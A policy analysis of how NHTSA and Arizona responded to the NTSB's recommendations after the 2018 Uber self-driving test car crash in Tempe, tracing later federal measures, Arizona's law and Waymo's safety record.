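The Board asked NHTSA for less than Homendy's remarks might suggest. It accepted that performance standards for automated driving would be hard to write, and asked NHTSA only to require developers to report on their testing and to review the reports. The Truth About Cars reported that Poland called the proposals "low-hanging fruit". H-19-48 also does not specify what should happen when NHTSA finds a plan inadequate. The NTSB discussed giving NHTSA power to approve plans in its analysis, but in the recommendation it asked the agency only to "determine" whether they contain appropriate safeguards.

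The Board's requests to Arizona were firmer. Under H-19-49, developers would have to apply before testing. Their applications would need a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators, and measures to prevent crashes or make them less severe. Under H-19-50, a group of experts would evaluate each application before the state granted a permit. In H-19-51, the Board asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state officials, to tell every state about the crash and encourage states to take the same two steps.

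### Why the probable cause omits NHTSA

The Board named Arizona's transportation department in the probable cause but left out NHTSA, which Homendy had criticised more. The Board does not seem to have removed NHTSA at the meeting. Eckert Seamans reported that it adopted everything without amendment, and Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) gives the vote on the probable cause as 3–0. *Highly Automated Vehicles*, Sumwalt's (2019) testimony for a Senate hearing the next day, contains a draft marked as subject to change until the Board adopted the report, and the probable cause in that draft already named Arizona's department but not NHTSA. Homendy voted for that text, and no account of the meeting mentions her trying to change it.

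The NTSB does not explain the choice. The most likely reason is that NHTSA usually regulates vehicles, while the states regulate drivers and the use of vehicles on their roads. Mind Matters quotes Aarian Marshall of Wired as saying that, technically, regulating the testing of self-driving cars "falls to the states". Arizona could have required Uber ATG to submit an application before it began testing, so the state's inaction is more directly connected to the crash.

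This division is also the best objection to Homendy's putting NHTSA first. The NTSB answered that the division does not fit a test car well, because the computer and the operator may share control. It added that, without a comprehensive federal policy, states had no effective way to judge a developer's testing. This makes NHTSA partly, though indirectly, responsible for what the states failed to do.

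The Board named NHTSA in other cases. In its later report on a fatal Tesla crash at Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, it listed the agency's inaction as a contributing factor. But it had already warned NHTSA about the problem in that case. After a 2016 crash, it had asked the agency to verify that carmakers limit partly automated systems to the conditions they were designed for, and NHTSA had replied that it had no current plans to develop a method for doing so. The Tempe recommendations to NHTSA and Arizona were both new, so the lack of an earlier warning cannot fully explain why the Board named Arizona but not NHTSA.

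### Landsberg and Sumwalt on NHTSA

Homendy's colleagues also criticized NHTSA. Transport Topics reported that Landsberg said at the meeting that government needed to "lead at the front" and not leave everything to "the manufacturers and the marketing departments". In his concurring statement, under the heading "NHTSA's Inaction", he wrote that the Board had "chastised" the agency for not giving the states definitive leadership. Because the guidance was only advisory, he said, safety depended on whether a company chose to follow it or a state wanted to supervise more closely.

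Landsberg conceded that advancing technology while preserving safety was complex, but he still wanted NHTSA to "create appropriate safety regulation", which goes further than the recommendations he had voted for. He argued that regulations need not freeze a young technology because they can change as experience grows. Sumwalt's testimony was more restrained about test cars, but he called NHTSA's habit of reacting to problems with partly automated cars already on sale "misguided".

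## The case for voluntary guidance and how the dispute has gone since

On the day of the Board's meeting, NHTSA said only that it welcomed the NTSB's report and would "carefully review it", Krisher reported. The agency answered its critics the next morning, 20 November 2019, when its acting administrator, James Owens, testified to the Senate commerce committee alongside Sumwalt.

### What Owens told the Senate

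In his prepared statement, Owens described NHTSA's policy as a "flexible, non-regulatory approach". He said developers were still making significant improvements, and "if we establish standards too quickly, we run the risk of stymieing innovation". NHTSA would study how the technologies performed and set standards once the technologies were proven.

Owens said the agency could protect the public in the meantime. It can force a recall of any vehicle or part that poses an unreasonable safety risk, even if no standard covers it, and manufacturers that hide a safety problem face penalties. He cited a 2015 recall of 1.4 million vehicles over a cybersecurity weakness.

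Owens's remark about innovation answered a question from Senator Maria Cantwell about driver assistance, such as automatic braking and steering, in cars already on sale. FreightWaves' *Regulators waver on autonomous vehicle crash safety oversight* presented it as an answer about testing. When Cantwell asked about developers' safety reports, Owens gave a weaker defence, saying that the voluntary process encouraged companies to come forward with information and that developers were in constant contact with NHTSA's staff behind the scenes. His point about innovation also applies to self-driving cars, which were even less mature, but it is an argument against technical standards, not against requiring developers to file reports.

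Owens said companies were responsible for training and supervising their test drivers properly. Cantwell later asked in writing what NHTSA had known about Uber's testing before the crash. The agency did not mention Uber in its reply, but said that it "does not regulate the testing of advanced technologies" and makes recommendations to states, which may regulate it. This was a clear admission that no federal agency was supervising the tests, and it supported Homendy's case.

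Senator Tammy Duckworth came close to Homendy's accusation when she said she was increasingly concerned that NHTSA was "more focused on technology than on safety".

### The written refusal

NHTSA (2020) replied formally to the Board on 6 March, within the 90-day deadline. The agency wrote that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate the information in a safety report. It therefore did not think it appropriate to require reports "at this time", and called the voluntary approach "the best and quickest way" to achieve transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider when there was more agreement.

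This argument has some merit, because an official with no agreed standard might approve a bad plan, and the developer could then advertise the government's approval.

But Homendy and her colleagues had voted for compulsory, evaluated plans, which is less than a technical standard. A regulator can ask a company who watches the video of the driver without a consensus on how well software should recognise pedestrians. Owens had also told the Senate that most companies approached NHTSA before publishing their reports, and that his staff were ready to give technical feedback. Those staff could presumably have told a company that its plan for supervising operators was thin.

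Voluntary reporting grew slowly. The year after the Board's report, 23 of the 66 companies with California testing permits had filed a voluntary report, according to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*.

### Arizona's reply

Arizona's officials had their own reasons for light rules. Governor Ducey set up an oversight committee in his 2015 order, but it met only twice. A committee representative told NTSB investigators that many other states' laws "stifled innovation and did not substantially increase safety", IEEE Spectrum reported. The committee saw no need for more action as long as companies followed the order and existing law. It had little evidence for that judgement, because neither the committee nor the state's transport and public safety departments had collected any information from companies to monitor their safety.

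At a symposium five days before the Board met, Kevin Biesty, the transportation department's deputy director for policy, blamed "two road users that were not using the system as it was designed", according to KJZZ's *Self-Driving Uber Crash In Tempe The Subject Of Federal Meeting Next Week*. He meant Herzberg and Vasquez. The Board agreed that both had contributed to the crash, but found that Uber ATG and Biesty's department had too.

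At the same event Jack Sellers, who chaired the State Transportation Board, said there was a "huge difference" between the technology in Uber's car and that in the cars of Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project. This supports a reasonable objection to new rules, that careful companies should not be burdened because of Uber's conduct. Sellers's distinction has held up well in Waymo's case. But the state had no reports it could use to tell careful companies from careless ones, and a company with a good safety plan would lose little by submitting it.

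KJZZ also quoted Patricia Doersch, a lawyer at Squire Patton Boggs, who said that NTSB recommendations involve little cost-benefit analysis. She was right about the Tempe recommendations, for which the Board gave no estimate of costs or lives saved.

### Whether delay costs lives

The most serious potential harm from a rule is delay. If self-driving cars will eventually be much safer than human drivers, each month of delay means deaths that the cars would have prevented, so a rule that prevented some deaths in testing could still increase deaths overall. Senator Gary Peters told the 2019 hearing that nearly a hundred people were dying on American roads every day, and that delay "should not be an option".

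In *Hit the Road, Mac*, Jeff Farrah (2026), head of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, made the same case to the committee. He cited a Chamber of Progress study estimating that replacing 1.3 percent of California's drivers with automated vehicles could have prevented 411 deaths between 2020 and 2022, and replacing 13 percent could have prevented 1,342. Replacing ten times as many drivers prevents only about three times as many deaths in these estimates, so they apparently rest on the optimistic assumption that the most dangerous drivers would switch first.

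The argument depends on how long a rule would delay deployment. Writing a safety plan and having NHTSA read it might take months if the agency were short of staff, but much of that work overlaps with what a competent developer should do anyway. Careless testing also causes delay. Uber ATG kept its cars off public roads for nine months after the crash, though no federal rule required it to. Peters wanted Congress to pass a federal framework quickly, so his impatience didn't support leaving things as they were.

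Self-driving cars also save almost no lives during testing. Senator Richard Blumenthal said at the hearing that companies had driven 2.1 million test miles in California the previous year. Human drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so they would have caused about 0.02 deaths over that distance. Nearly all the benefit of testing comes from getting a large, safe fleet on the road sooner.

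*Sen. Cantwell Opening Statement* (2026) quotes a witness, Professor Smith, who replied that people are dying "not because we are careful about automated driving" but because the country is careless about safety generally.

### The fate of the two recommendations

NHTSA had asked the Board to classify its March 2020 reply as acceptable, but the Board refused. By February 2021 the Board listed both H-19-47, on requiring reports, and H-19-48, on evaluating them, as "Open—Unacceptable Response", according to NTSB (2021). NHTSA's list still showed both as open in June 2026.

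NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, as it stood in August 2026, lists only two of the six Tempe recommendations as closed. One asked the state administrators' association to spread the word, and the Board closed it in December 2020 as acceptable action. The other concerned Uber ATG's safety management system and was closed in April 2024, after another developer had bought the unit. The NTSB also states that no federal safety risk management requirements exist for testing automated vehicles on public roads.

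In December 2020, NHTSA reopened the question of whether to use guidance, regulation or both when it asked for comments on a safety framework for automated driving. It said that companies carry out rigorous safety analysis before they test on public roads. The NTSB replied that this description was "probably unrealistic".

Besides Tempe, the Board cited an automated shuttle that had a minor crash in Las Vegas on its first day of operation. The shuttle's operator, Keolis, had declared to NHTSA that a trained attendant would always be positioned to take control, but investigators found that the attendant could not easily reach the manual controller. The case suggests that requiring such declarations does little unless somebody checks them, which supports H-19-48 more than H-19-47.

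### Federal measures since 2020

In 2020, NHTSA introduced its first new measure, AV TEST, a voluntary programme for sharing information about road tests. NHTSA did not evaluate what companies sent, and the NTSB complained that developers largely ignored the guidelines for responding.

NHTSA went further in 2021, with a standing order that requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. It imposed this duty without first having a technical standard for automated driving, which is good evidence against its 2020 position. A crash report is easier to define than a good safety plan, but it comes too late to do what Homendy wanted. Such an order would have required Uber ATG to report Herzberg's death, but not its earlier decision to put only one person in the car.

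NHTSA has since revised the order. In his speech *National AV Safety Forum*, Jonathan Morrison, the agency's administrator in Trump's second term, listed "prioritizing reporting requirements to focus on safety" among its achievements of the past year. He also announced the first major guidance for developers since the 2017 document whose title Homendy had mocked. It would begin with remote operation, in which people advise or steer a car from elsewhere.

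Other parts of the programme remove obstacles. NHTSA plans to amend standards on gear shifting, defrosting and windscreen wipers that assume a human driver. It also asked for comments on whether to exempt Zoox's robotaxi, which has no manual controls. To grant the exemption, NHTSA must find the vehicle at least as safe as one that meets the standards, so the agency does judge some developers' safety evidence in advance. An ordinary car with added sensors, like Uber ATG's Volvo, typically needs no exemption and so avoids that scrutiny.

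Morrison's most important announcement was that NHTSA is working towards minimum performance standards for automated driving, which would go beyond what the Board asked for in 2019. He added that no government had yet written requirements objective enough for a federal standard, which suggests Owens was right that such standards are difficult to write. That difficulty also makes waiting for standards a poor reason to postpone reports, since the wait has already lasted more than six years.

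An attempt in Congress to pass a law on automated vehicles failed in 2018, and in February 2026 Farrah was still asking for a federal framework, this time as part of a surface transport bill. Cantwell said some witnesses favoured a "safety case", in which a company sets out its argument and evidence that a vehicle is safe, but she doubted this would be enough without strong oversight. A law would give Homendy what she asked for if it made developers submit a safety case before testing and had NHTSA judge it, but not if companies only had to keep one on file. Cantwell also worried that a federal law might override state rules in unclear ways, which could leave less supervision than before.

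None of these measures clearly provides both a compulsory plan and an official to judge it:

| Measure | Compulsory? | Official review of test plans? |
|---|---|---|
| AV TEST, 2020 | No | No |
| Crash-reporting order, 2021 | Yes | No, companies report after a crash |
| New federal guidance | No | None announced |
| Federal performance standards, in preparation | They would be | No, they would measure how well the system drives |
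| Safety case, under discussion in Congress | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |
| Arizona's written statement | Yes, for cars with nobody inside | No sign of the expert review the Board wanted |

### Arizona's law now

Arizona put its rules into statute in 2021 with HB 2813, which the Arizona Department of Transportation (2025) describes in slides as "codifying current processes" for testing and operation. The legislature therefore seems to have made permanent much of what the Board had criticised.

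Companies running cars with nobody inside in Arizona must still file a written statement of compliance, according to the US Department of Energy's Alternative Fuels Data Center. The state will suspend or revoke permission if a company breaks the law, but the statement is much less than the risk plan the NTSB requested. The NTSB lists neither of its recommendations to Arizona as closed.

### Recalls and makers' claims

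Owens's confidence in recalls has proved better founded for cars in service than for testing. Morrison said that NHTSA had opened a number of defect investigations into developers of automated vehicles and overseen several recalls, and he called the agency a "cop on the beat". A recall can fix dangerous software in every car that runs it, but it is less clear how one would have dealt with Uber ATG's poor supervision of its operators.

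NHTSA also needs staff to use this power. Cantwell, a critic of the administration, said in 2026 that the agency had lost a quarter of its employees, that its automation office had at one point been down to four people, and that NHTSA had opened 41 percent fewer recall investigations in 2025 than in 2024. The last figure covers all vehicles, not just automated ones, but staff shortages would weaken Owens's case considerably and make it harder for NHTSA to evaluate test plans.

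In August 2021, in her first interview as chair, Homendy told Bloomberg News that manufacturers must "be honest in what their technology does and does not do", in an article carried by Insurance Journal. She said that television advertisements gave the false impression that cars could drive themselves, and that most of the state highway safety officials at a recent conference believed some models could. "I was stunned," she said. NHTSA had just opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot, but Homendy praised the company's cooperation with the NTSB and said she did not want to single it out.

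Owens had told the Senate that NHTSA or the Federal Trade Commission could act against a misleading product name. But it was California that eventually forced Tesla to change its marketing, according to Cantwell, who blamed the lack of federal rules.

In the same interview, Homendy said she heard a lot about innovation and investment but was "not hearing a lot about safety". This is a milder form of her 2019 complaint and is not aimed at NHTSA. She was talking about transport technology in general, including commercial space flight, and did not repeat her call for compulsory test plans.

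### Waymo's record

The best evidence for the industry is Waymo's safety record. Farrah cited the company's own review of more than 56.7 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers and 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse. He said that in San Francisco, Waymo had 0.87 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 8.04 for human drivers.

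Waymo analysed its own performance, and the result depends on how well it matched human drivers to the roads its cars use, but the difference is too large to dismiss. At the 2019 hearing Blumenthal cited a RAND Corporation calculation that a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was as safe as human drivers. (The transcript drops the word "million".) Human drivers would be expected to cause about three deaths over that distance, with only about a one in 20 chance of causing none. Injury crashes are far more common than deaths, so Waymo's 56.7 million miles are plenty for comparing injury crash rates but too few to establish how death rates compare.

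Events in November 2026 also supported the other side. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide while continuing to operate on city streets. A low average crash rate can coexist with serious mistakes in unusual situations. California acted before anyone was injured, whereas Arizona suspended Uber ATG only after Herzberg had died.

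Regulators can't learn from the crash figures or the freeway ban how to supervise a company that is just starting to test. Waymo's figures come from cars good enough to run without anyone at the wheel, whereas Uber ATG's car in 2018 still needed an attentive operator and a company that checked on her to be tested safely. Judging early tests by Waymo's results also leaves out developers that gave up or had a bad crash before they had a mature fleet to measure.

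Waymo's history contradicts the strongest claims on both sides. The company grew in Arizona under rules that Homendy considered a failure, so light regulation does not always end in disaster. It also grew in California, where permit and operator training requirements did not stop it from building what may be the safest large fleet on American roads.
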